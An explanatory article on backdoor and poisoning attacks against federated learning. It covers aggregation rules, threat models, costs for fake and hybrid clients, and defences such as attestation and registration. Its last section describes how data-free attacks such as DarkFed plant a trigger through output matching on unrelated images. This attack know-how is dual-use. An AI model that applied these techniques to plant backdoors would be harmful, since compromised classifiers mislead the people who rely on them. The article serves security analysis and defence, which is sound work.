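# Data-free backdoor attacks in federated learning: how they work, how long they last and how to defend against them

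## How federated learning works and where a backdoor enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the clients' changes into a new shared model, the global model, and sends it out for further training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because the photos and typed messages on them are good training material but often too private to gather in a data centre.

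Keeping data private on the clients weakens security, because the server's operator cannot inspect what a client trained on or check whether it trained honestly. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose when an input carries a particular pattern, and behave normally otherwise.

### One round of training

Suppose a carmaker wants to train a traffic-sign classifier on images from its customers' cars without collecting the images. The classifier is a neural network, which we can treat here as a long list of numbers called weights. Training happens in rounds, often thousands of them.

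A round begins with selection. The server draws $m$ cars at random from those available and sends each one the current global model, $G_t$, where $t$ counts the rounds. Each selected car then trains that model on its own labelled images by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of images, measures how far the model's answers lie from the correct labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch. After one or more passes through its data, car $k$ holds a local model, $L_k$. It subtracts the model it received from the model it now has and sends the server the difference, which is its update:

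$$\Delta_k = L_k - G_t$$

The server then applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the updates into a new global model. The standard rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. In its original form it gives each client a weight in proportion to the number of training examples the client holds, $n_k$:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{n_k}{n_1 + \dots + n_m}\,\Delta_k$$

A simpler version counts every selected client the same:

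$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_k$$

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging neural networks works by training two digit-recognition networks, each on a different small set of images, and averaging their weights. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In every round of FedAvg, the networks share their starting weights because all selected clients begin from $G_t$.

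The choice between the two formulas matters for security because the server gets $n_k$ only from the client. Suppose a single weight in the global model is 0.50, and three cars with 100 images each send updates to it of +0.06, +0.03 and −0.06. The average change is +0.01, so the weight rises to 0.51. If the third car falsely reports 400 images, the data-weighted formula gives it two thirds of the total, and the weight falls to 0.475 instead of rising. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a "weight attack". In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated a milder version, with one client tripling its reported total. Among ten selected clients with equal holdings, this would raise the client's share from 10% to 25%.

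Equal weights remove the incentive to lie, since the reported number no longer enters the formula. They also discard information, because a car with ten images counts as much as a car with ten thousand. A possible compromise is to limit the size of the dataset each client contributes, which *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) recommends as a defence against data poisoning. But equal weights prevent only this one kind of manipulation. A client can still send a larger update, an attacker with several clients still gets several shares, and a fake client invented by the attacker gets a full share even though it has no data.

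FedAvg remains the default in practice. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys fourteen federated-learning platforms and simulators. All fourteen offer FedAvg, and the survey lists no security guarantee for eleven of them. The other three include robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average with formulas meant to limit the influence of malicious updates.

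The attacker therefore inserts the backdoor through the update a client sends to the server. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has taken over a client and controls its local data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, and who can change all three from round to round. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule or the training of honest clients. The basic protocol gives the server no way to verify that an update came from honest training, and some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

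### Many devices or a few organisations

Federated systems come in two broad kinds. Cross-device systems train on large numbers of phones or other consumer devices, while cross-silo systems link a small number of organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give these typical characteristics:

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
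|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Availability | Only a fraction at any one time | Almost always available |
| Participation | Usually once per training task | Possibly every round |
| Identity | Server cannot address a particular client | Server knows each client by name |

These differences affect an attacker's chances. A malicious phone is one of millions and can take part only if the server selects it, which may never happen. A malicious hospital may take part in every round, but its partners know who it is and probably have a contract with it.

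Cross-device learning is the more established of the two. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has used it on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestion, text selection and smart replies, and that Apple has used it for Siri and the QuickType keyboard. The paper also describes a Japanese model for Gboard, Google's keyboard, that was trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices per round. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, which works out to an average of slightly more than two rounds per contributing device.

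Daly and colleagues, however, mainly describe a new system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Training takes place on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas whose contents the operator cannot read. Google already trains Gboard models this way. Because the phone never computes an update, a malicious owner could falsify the data but could not tamper with the training or the weights. Attacks that depend on a crafted update apply to the older design, in which clients do their own training.

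Adoption of cross-silo learning remains limited, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025), which draws on interviews with 21 people who work on such systems. One platform developer said the main bottlenecks were organisational and contractual rather than technical, and saw momentum in the pharmaceutical industry. *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (Deutsche Telekom, 2026) describes the company Apheris's working networks, one of which links hospitals with data from more than 50,000 patients, while another joins nine pharmaceutical companies in work on structural biology. Banks seem to be at an earlier stage, judging by *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), which tests fraud detection across financial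 institutions on synthetic data only and calls for validation on real transactions before any production use.

### When clients hold different data

Much of statistics assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are usually non-IID, because their make-up differs from client to client. A car in a city centre passes many stop signs, while a car on the motorway sees almost nothing but speed limit signs. Clients may differ in their labels, as in this example, in the appearance of their inputs (snow on the signs in one region, glare in another), or in how much data they hold.

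McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had images of only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still trained a model to recognise all ten, but much more slowly. With one choice of training settings, it took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when they shuffled the images before dividing them.

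Differences between clients' data slow training, but the bigger problem for a defender is that they make attacks harder to detect. A client that has seen only threes and eights sends an update quite different from that of a client with ones and sevens, even though both are honest. An unusual update is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

The traffic-sign example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors in neural networks. *BadNets* considers a customer who pays an outside party to train a model, but its definitions also apply to federated learning. The classifier sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. The attacker wants it to classify a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a yellow square on it about the size of a Post-it note. The yellow square is the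 trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. When the square is absent, the classifier should be as accurate as a model without the backdoor.

Let $f(x)$ be the label the model gives to image $x$, let $T(x)$ be the same image with the trigger added, and let $y^*$ be the target label. A backdoored model labels ordinary images correctly but assigns the target label to triggered ones, so $f(T(x)) = y^*$.

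A backdoor's trigger can be a feature already present in the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish these semantic triggers from pixel patterns, which someone must insert into the digital image. In one of their examples, an attacker wants cars to interpret a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The advertisement is already on hundreds of billboards, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more once the backdoor is in the model.

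Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label, leaving out images that truly have that label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered images labelled } y^* \text{ whose true label is not } y^*}{\text{all triggered images whose true label is not } y^*}$$

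A test set might contain 1,000 signs, 200 of them speed limits. The tester puts a yellow square on each of the other 800. If the model classifies 600 of those as speed limits, the ASR is 75%. The 200 real speed limits are excluded because a correct answer on them would look like a success for the attacker. A clean model will usually score a little above zero too, since it misclassifies some signs with or without the yellow square, so the ASR is most informative when compared with a clean model's.

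An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to have high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor. High main-task accuracy keeps the backdoor hidden because an operator normally checks a model on held-out images, and if none of these contains the trigger, a backdoored model can pass as easily as a clean one.

Other attackers only want to make the model worse. Researchers call these attacks untargeted, or Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave arbitrarily. An untargeted attack on the sign classifier would lower its accuracy on signs of every kind, and the operator's routine tests would detect a large enough drop. But Shejwalkar and colleagues consider untargeted attacks especially relevant to production systems, because they can go unnoticed for a long time and affect a very large number of users. Measuring accuracy alone can expose an untargeted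 attack but may miss a backdoor completely, so the two kinds of attack call for different tests.

### Poisoning the training data

The usual way to create a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu and colleagues copied some images from a set of correctly labelled signs and pasted the yellow square onto each copy, scaled to the size of the sign. They relabelled the copied stop signs as "speed limit", added the copies to the original images, and trained the network on the mixture with a standard algorithm.

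The network trains on both plain stop signs labelled "stop" and similar stop signs that have a yellow square added and are labelled "speed limit". Since the square separates the two groups, the network learns to rely on it. The untouched images also keep the network accurate on images without the square.

A compromised car in the federated system can do the same with the images it already holds. It poisons some of them, follows the training procedure exactly, and sends an update that contains the backdoor along with some of what the model has correctly learned about road signs. This is data poisoning. If the attacker also interferes with the training procedure or edits the weights before sending them, Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack model poisoning.

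Both forms are harder for a fake client. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who emulates clients in software, with no real users behind them. Such a client receives the global model, and the attacker can choose a trigger and a target label. But the client has no images of stop signs to paste the yellow square on, and no correctly labelled signs to preserve the model's accuracy. If it trained only on unrelated pictures with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit", the model could learn to predict "speed limit" whether or not a square was present, and the drop in main-task accuracy would reveal the attack.

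## Stating the threat: what data the attacker has and how many clients

An attacker with 200 fake clients and no road-sign images poses a different problem from a dishonest employee at one hospital who can alter real patient records. A defence against the first may have no effect on the second. Before testing or protecting a system, its operator therefore needs a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

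Shejwalkar and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's knowledge and capability. Knowledge covers whether the attacker can see the global model's weights and whose data the attacker can read. Capability covers whether the attacker tampers with a client's data or directly with its updates, and whether this happens once before training or repeatedly. Of the eight combinations they list, they consider two realistic. In one, the attacker poisons the data on some devices once and never sees the model. In the other, the attacker breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server selects one of them, and forges updates throughout training.

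Both of these attackers hold real data. Even the least informed attacker in the scheme can read whatever is on the compromised clients, so the scheme has no place for a fake client with nothing on it. A threat model for data-free attacks needs a separate entry for data, and it should give the number of malicious clients as a count as well as a percentage. For the traffic-sign classifier, it might look like this:

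| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The model labels stop signs with a yellow square "speed limit" and stays accurate on all other signs |
| Position | The attacker controls clients only; the carmaker's server is honest |
| Task data | None, though the attacker may use unrelated images |
| Knowledge | The global model, in rounds when the server selects a malicious client, but not the aggregation rule or other clients' updates |
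| Malicious clients | 20 fake clients in a total of 100 |
| Participation | The server draws 20 clients at random each round |

### What "no data" can mean

Researchers use "data-free" and similar phrases for quite different situations. At one extreme, the attacker has no data of any kind, only the global models that the server sends out. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, showed in simulation that this can be enough to ruin a model. Their attacker makes up a second model, $B$, with the same architecture as the global model but random weights, so that it does little better than guessing. In each round, every selected fake client sends the update

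$$\Delta = \lambda\,(B - G_t)$$

which points from the current global model towards $B$, multiplied by a large factor $\lambda$. Because $B$ never changes, the pushes add up over the rounds. Random noise would push in a new direction every time, and Cao and Gong suspect that such pushes cancel out.

In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, the attack needed ten fake clients to reduce a model trained with FedAvg to random guessing. The trimmed mean, a robust rule that discards the most extreme values for each weight before averaging, was more resistant, but 100 fakes still lowered accuracy on a set of shopping records by 32%, compared with at most 4% for two simpler attacks. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes a later attack that assumes equally little knowledge. With 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fakes, it made the global model nearly useless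 in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and training method.

Other attackers make their own data. The simplest kind is random noise in the shape of an image, one of the options in DarkFed. In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) instead use the global model to synthesise images. They first tried sending random weights, but Multi-Krum, a robust rule that keeps only updates close to one another, rejected more than 93% of them. One variant of their attack passes a random picture through a small trainable filter and adjusts the filter until the global model rates every class as equally likely. The other trains a network to generate pictures that the global model does not assign to a certain class, and labels them all as that class.

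Training on either kind of picture damages the model. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and drew ten per round. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 50% to about 24%, even with Multi-Krum in place. They call the relative loss of accuracy, about 51%, the "attack success rate", so this figure is not comparable with the ASR of a backdoor.

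An attacker can also use real photographs unrelated to the task. In *DABS* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), a malicious server uses Tiny-ImageNet, a public image collection, to train a very narrow strand of a neural network to react strongly to a trigger and hardly at all to anything else. Every ten rounds, the server replaces the corresponding strand of the global model with this one. The rest of the model still classifies ordinary images, and the server needs neither labels nor any images from the clients' task. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, the final ASR was above 99% for both triggers tested, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

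An attack that uses unrelated images can still require task data. The attacker in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) plants the backdoor with images from outside the task, but mixes them with main-task data. In *Fake or Compromised?* by Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), the attacker needs very little task data, because it takes real examples from a few clients and trains a generative model to produce more like them.

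Some attacks that sound data-free rely on the attacker's own local data. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang et al., 2025) describes its attack as needing no access to real client data, but the attacker trains on clean data held by the one client it controls, so the phrase can only refer to other clients' data. In *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li et al., 2026), the attacker can prepare a trigger on public images, but the malicious client still trains on its own labelled examples, which must include some from the target class.

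An attack counts as data-free here if it uses no task data, meaning no real examples from the problem the model is learning to solve. Noise, synthesised images and unrelated photographs are all compatible with that. The table places the main attacks by data, position and goal:

| Source | Data the attacker uses | Who attacks | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gong | None | Fake clients | Lower accuracy |
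| Huang and colleagues | Images synthesised from the global model | Clients the attacker has inserted | Lower accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | Unrelated photographs | The server | Backdoor |
| Li and colleagues | Unrelated photographs or noise | Fake clients | Backdoor |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | Images generated from a few clients' real data | A few compromised clients and many fakes | Lower accuracy |
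| Qin and colleagues | One client's task data | One compromised client | Backdoor |
| Zhai and colleagues | One client's task data, sometimes with public images | One malicious client | Backdoor |

Only DarkFed combines all three features of the threat: no task data, a backdoor, and clients as the attackers. Li and colleagues call it the first data-free backdoor attack in federated learning. Earlier work by Sun and colleagues comes close in one comparison, where a single malicious client sends the altered strand in every round. With a white patch as the trigger, the final attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9% when all clients had similar data and 84% when their data differed. With a logo as the trigger, the rates were 9% with similar data and 13% with differing data. Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker and less stable results to averaging, which mixes the client's altered model with clean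 ones, whereas a server can edit the global model directly.

Cao and Gong suggest another approach, replacing their useless model $B$ with a backdoored one, but leave it to future work. There is therefore little direct evidence on data-free backdoors from clients. Much of the evidence about the threat has to come from data-free attacks that only lower accuracy, or from backdoor attacks by clients with real data.

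A threat model's entry for data should also reflect what an attacker could easily obtain. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that public data can replace stolen data if it resembles what the clients hold. Anyone can photograph a stop sign, so the carmaker should also test against attackers who have some task data. Detailed records of a rare disease are much harder to get. Huang and colleagues argue that even when data is available, an attacker who doesn't need it saves effort and can more easily automate attacks on many systems.

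### Fake, hybrid and compromised clients

The other main part of a threat statement is how many clients the attacker controls and how the attacker came to control them. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, some studies assume that the attacker has taken over less than 1% of the genuine clients, while others assume that the attacker has added fake clients amounting to more than 10%. The first assumption suits well-protected systems such as Gboard and Siri, and the second suits poorly secured platforms or a model trained on the users of a social network with many fake accounts.

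Mozaffari and colleagues describe a hybrid attacker between these, who compromises a few genuine clients and uses their data to supply many fake ones. They think this fits devices such as traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers, where criminals already sell access to hijacked machines. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a related case in which one malicious client creates extra identities, known as Sybils, to amplify the effect of its poisoned model.

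To compare costs, Mozaffari and colleagues assume that access to a hijacked device costs \$1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application and so holds real data. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must buy access to 10,000 devices, at a cost of \$10,000. Fake clients need no real data, so 100 of them cost \$100. A hybrid attacker with three compromised clients and 97 fake ones pays \$300, because the attacker must buy access to 300 devices to find three with data.

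They then simulated attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 original clients. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when about 10% of all clients were malicious. Besides the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, the table includes the median, which takes the middle value for each weight, and norm-bounding, which shrinks any update above a set size.

| Aggregation rule | 112 fakes (\$112) | 1 compromised, 110 fakes (\$111) | 5 compromised, 106 fakes (\$500) | 100 compromised (\$10,000) |
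|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Norm-bounding (strict limit) | 26 | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| Trimmed mean | 40 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| Multi-Krum | 1 | 35 | 48 | 49 |

For this task, a hybrid attacker with five compromised clients did nearly as much damage as one with 100. Even a single compromised client made a large difference, although it had no images from three of the ten classes and only one image of an aeroplane.

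However, the comparison does not isolate the value of data, because the attackers with only fakes used Cao and Gong's method, which ignores the server's aggregation rule, while the others used a method tailored to each rule. Part of the gap may therefore come from better knowledge of the defence. In a more informative test by Mozaffari and colleagues, the attacker with five compromised clients gave the fakes copies of the stolen images instead of newly generated ones, and the loss under Multi-Krum dropped from 48 points to less than 7. The copies made the malicious updates too similar to one another, which left the attacker less room to find a damaging update.

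The damage also depends heavily on the task. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,400 clients, 378 fake clients lowered the accuracy of a model using the median rule by only 2.5 points. Because all these attacks aimed to lower accuracy, the results do not show how much it would cost a hybrid attacker to plant a backdoor. The dollar figures rest on assumed prices. They are useful for comparing attackers, but an operator should replace them with estimates for its own system.

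### The case that the threat is small

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom were at Google Research, argue that poisoning poses little danger to production systems, partly because compromising enough clients would be difficult and expensive. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically gave the attacker 20% to 50% of all clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker who bought phones would pay about \$25 for each and then have to gain full control of it. An attacker who hijacked other people's phones would have to evade anti-malware services and keep up with frequent changes to the app. Anyone who controlled that many phones could also make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

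Drawing on surveys and discussions among specialists, they put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons data. For one who forges updates, which requires deeper access to the device, they put it at 0.01%. They then tested attacks at these levels. With plain FedAvg, the model's accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients forge updates |
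|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe FedAvg as highly robust on this evidence. That seems fair for data poisoning, but less so for forged updates, under which the Purchase model lost nine points. They report the FEMNIST loss from forged updates as ten points in the introduction but about two in the results.

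The case is stronger for systems with a simple defence. With norm-bounding or another robust rule, attacks by 1% of clients reduce accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a longer test, in which 0.1% of clients forged updates over 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. They attribute the robustness of cross-device systems mainly to random selection, because many rounds include no malicious clients when those clients are this rare.

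For cross-silo systems, they tested only data poisoning, which had no effect even on FedAvg. They dismissed forged updates as impractical because an attacker would have to stay inside the systems of a bank or hospital for a long time, or persuade the organisation to break its contract and risk prosecution. This argument about motives is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it.

The study's main limitation here is that it covers only untargeted attacks, and a small loss of accuracy does not rule out a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues note in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, while untargeted attacks of the same kind fail even against unprotected systems. But backdoors can also fail when few clients are malicious. When Li and colleagues tested two established backdoor attacks against norm-bounding, the ASR was about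 98% with 20% malicious clients and about 0.5% with 1%.

Cao and Gong raise two further objections. The first is that security depends on the worst case. A single compromised client can do serious damage if the server selects it near the end of training, when few rounds remain to repair the model. This is unlikely in any one training run, but an operator that trains many models will eventually encounter it.

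Their second objection matters more for data-free attacks. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% apply to compromised clients, so an attacker who can create fake clients can exceed them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out. They write that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix that before deploying federated learning. Cao and Gong reply that software can imitate many phones on one computer at little cost. Both sides rely on simulations, and neither tested whether a real service would admit such clients.

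### Controls on who may join

One way an operator can limit fake clients is device attestation, in which the server admits a client only with a cryptographically signed statement that it is a genuine device running an unmodified app. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention SafetyNet, an Android attestation service that Google has since replaced with Play Integrity. A phone imitated in software should fail this check, so the attacker would have to buy or hijack real phones. Buying 200,000 phones at \$25 each would cost \$5 million, while hijacking that many would cost \$200,000 at the price Mozaffari and colleagues assume. They think large numbers of fake clients could not join Gboard or Siri, but warn that such clients might be able to join applications built on third-party software.

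Attestation covers the device and the software, but not the data. An attacker can put mislabelled images on a genuine phone, and the unmodified app will train on them. The same gap remains in the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe, where phones upload their data to Google's servers for training.

A second control is registration, in which the operator checks each participant's identity and admits only those on a list. This is practical for a network of hospitals. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares registration with defences that inspect updates, and shows why inspection alone is a weak substitute. One of these defences, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. It worked perfectly while the Sybils sent identical updates, even when they made up 60% of all clients. Once each Sybil added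 its own random noise, the honest hospitals' updates were more alike than the Sybils' updates, and FoolsGold penalised the hospitals instead. The study also tests an attack that registration does not prevent, in which genuine hospitals train on their own data with inverted labels.

Identity checks can conflict with the privacy that makes federated learning attractive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a study of people with a rare disease. The organisers may not know who the patients are, so they have to invite the public, and patients may want to stay anonymous for fear of higher insurance premiums or trouble finding work. A study that lets anyone join without identification for these reasons is an easy target for fake participants.

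A third control limits how fast new clients can join. Suppose a system has a million genuine clients and admits at most 1,000 new ones a day. An attacker who wants fakes to make up 20% of the total has to add 250,000, which takes at least 250 days, and longer if honest clients take some of the places. This gives the operator time to notice an unusual stream of enrolments, though the limit does not itself identify fakes. It offers little protection to a small system, where adding 25 fakes to 100 genuine clients is enough to reach 20%.

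### How often the server selects a malicious client

A malicious client affects the model only in rounds for which the server selects it. Suppose there are $N$ clients in total, $a$ of them malicious, and the server draws $m$ at random each round. The average number of malicious clients in a round, and the probability that a round has none, are

$$\text{average} = \frac{ma}{N}, \qquad P(\text{none}) = \binom{N-a}{m}\bigg/\binom{N}{m}$$

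The second formula divides the number of ways to draw only honest clients by the number of possible draws. In the example threat model, 20 of the 100 clients are fake and the server draws 20 per round. A round therefore includes four fake clients on average, and only about 0.7% of rounds, or one in 150, include none.

An attacker with only one client must wait for the server to select it. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, it selects any given client with a probability of 10%, or five times in 50 rounds on average. Qin and colleagues give their attacker this level of participation. There is still about an 11% chance that the server selects the attacker at most twice in those 50 rounds, and a 0.5% chance that it never does. If a simulation runs such an attack only once, the result may therefore reflect a lucky or unlucky draw.

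Now take a population of a million, from which the server draws 1,000 clients per round:

| Malicious clients | Share of all clients | Average per round | Rounds with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 200,000 | 20% | 200 | Practically 0% |

The lone attacker now has only a 5% chance of taking part at least once in 50 rounds. Over 3,000 rounds, the server would select this client three times on average. The middle rows show the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, 0.01% for forged updates and 0.1% for poisoned data. An attacker would need 200,000 clients to have the same share as the 20 fakes among 100.

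If one of 100 clients is an attacker and the server draws ten clients per round, the attacker takes part in a tenth of all rounds. If 100 of a million clients are attackers and the server draws 1,000, at least one attacker also takes part in about a tenth of rounds. But the attacker's update is one of ten in the small system and usually one of 1,000 in the large one, so with equal weights and no enlarged updates, its effect on the average is 100 times smaller in the large system. Equally frequent participation is therefore not enough for results from a simulation with 100 clients to carry over to a large system.

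Percentages can mislead as well, because researchers calculate them differently. Cao and Gong divide the number of fake clients by the number of genuine ones, so their "10%" means 100 fakes added to 1,000 genuine clients, or 9.1% of the total. Mozaffari and colleagues divide by the total, so they would need 112 fakes to reach 10% with the same 1,000 genuine clients. The gap widens as the share of fakes grows. For example, fakes equal to 20% of the genuine clients are 16.7% of the total.

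The formulas also assume that every client is equally likely to be available. Phones are often offline, while an attacker can keep fake clients connected all the time. If only 50,000 of a million phones are available, 100 fake clients make up 0.2% of the clients the server can choose from, 20 times their share of the whole population. An operator should therefore calculate the odds from the clients available when a round begins.

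## How a backdoor is trained without task data

A fake client in the traffic-sign system receives a working classifier from the server but has no images of road signs to train it on. Training only on unrelated pictures with yellow squares would ruin the classifier, because nothing in that training preserves its ability to recognise signs. DarkFed, the data-free attack by Li and colleagues, avoids this by training the new classifier to match the received one. The attacker then needs only a shadow dataset, which consists of unrelated or synthetic images in a format the classifier accepts.

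### One objective with two parts

For each image $x$, a classifier computes one score per label, known as a logit, and answers with the label that scores highest. Let $s(x)$ be the scores from the global model that the fake client received, and $s'(x)$ the scores from the copy that it is training. The attacker leaves some shadow images clean ($D_c$) and adds the trigger to others ($D_p$). As before, $T(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger, and $y^*$ is the target label. Training adjusts the copy's weights to minimise

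$$\sum_{x \in D_c} \ell\big(s'(x),\, s(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x \in D_p} \ell\big(s'(T(x)),\, y^*\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far its two arguments disagree. The first sum keeps the copy's outputs on clean shadow images close to the original's, and the second ties the trigger to the target label. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues fixed it at 1.

The first sum needs no true labels because it uses the original model's scores as the target. The sign classifier might score a photograph of a dog 2.1 for "stop", 1.6 for "speed limit" and 0.4 for "warning". The copy only has to produce the same three scores, so it doesn't matter that none of the labels is correct. The two models are identical when training begins, so the first sum starts at its lowest possible value. As the second sum changes the weights to add the backdoor, the first penalises any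 change that alters the scores for dogs, boats or chairs.

This also preserves accuracy on road signs, to the extent that the network uses the same weights for both kinds of picture. Its early layers respond to edges, colours and simple shapes, which dogs and signs have in common, so a change that damaged sign recognition would often disturb the scores for dogs too. Some weights may matter only for signs. Training on the dog pictures does not keep those weights fixed, but it also does little to change them.

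The copy can learn the trigger from unrelated images by minimizing the second sum, because those images have little in common apart from the yellow square. Always answering "speed limit" would lower the second sum but raise the first, which grows when the scores of clean images change. The copy keeps both sums lowest by learning to detect the square and raise the "speed limit" score when it is present. A square on a real stop sign should then activate the same detector.

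However, the trigger may activate the backdoor too weakly to work on real traffic signs, even if it works on the attacker's own images. The sign classifier has no clear answer for a picture of a dog, so a small push towards "speed limit" can decide the result. A stop sign already gets a high score for "stop", which the trigger has to outweigh.

### Evidence from finished models

Li and colleagues took the objective from Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*. That work has nothing to do with federated learning. Its attacker downloads a finished model, plants a backdoor in it, and puts the altered version back into circulation. The method worked on several kinds of data:

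| Task | Substitute data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR on task inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Everyday photographs | 98.1% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of other objects | 90.4% | 89.4% | 99.7% |
| Face recognition | A different set of faces | 79.1% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Unrelated sentences | 83.6% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Income from census records | Forest records | 80.6% | 80.7% | 98.2% |

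The last two tasks have only two labels, so the ASR is less impressive than it looks. Clean models already gave the target label to 51% of the triggered reviews and 60% of the triggered census records.

Lv and colleagues also tested whether output matching is what preserves accuracy. They planted backdoors in two ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using pictures of faces as substitute data. With the full objective, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the clean models' 80.6% and 70.5%. When they used the ordinary training method from *BadNets* instead, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, while the ASR was still at least 99.95%. The models therefore learned the trigger easily from unrelated images either way, but kept their accuracy only with output matching. The comparison does not show whether the attacker needs the full list of scores,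 or whether labelling each image with the original model's top answer would be enough.

The backdoored model's agreement with the clean model on unrelated substitute data mostly carries over to the real task. Lv and colleagues compared the two models' scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores point in exactly the same direction. For CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.9999 on substitute images and 0.975 on the task's own images. For traffic signs it was slightly higher on the task images (0.998 against 0.993), and for census records it was lower on the task data (0.938 against 0.965). An attacker who can measure similarity only on substitute data may therefore overestimate how closely the models agree on the real task.

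The same is true of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, Lv and colleagues varied the size of a simple coloured square:

| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the image | ASR on substitute images | ASR on task images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 74% | 52% |
| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 92% | 87% |
| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 96% | 91% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 99% | 100% |

With the smallest square, the attacker would have overestimated the backdoor's success rate by 22 percentage points. The largest square showed no such gap, which fits the idea that a trigger must outweigh real evidence for another class. Small triggers can still work, since a 4 × 4 pattern that Lv and colleagues had optimised for the model reached a 91% success rate on task images.

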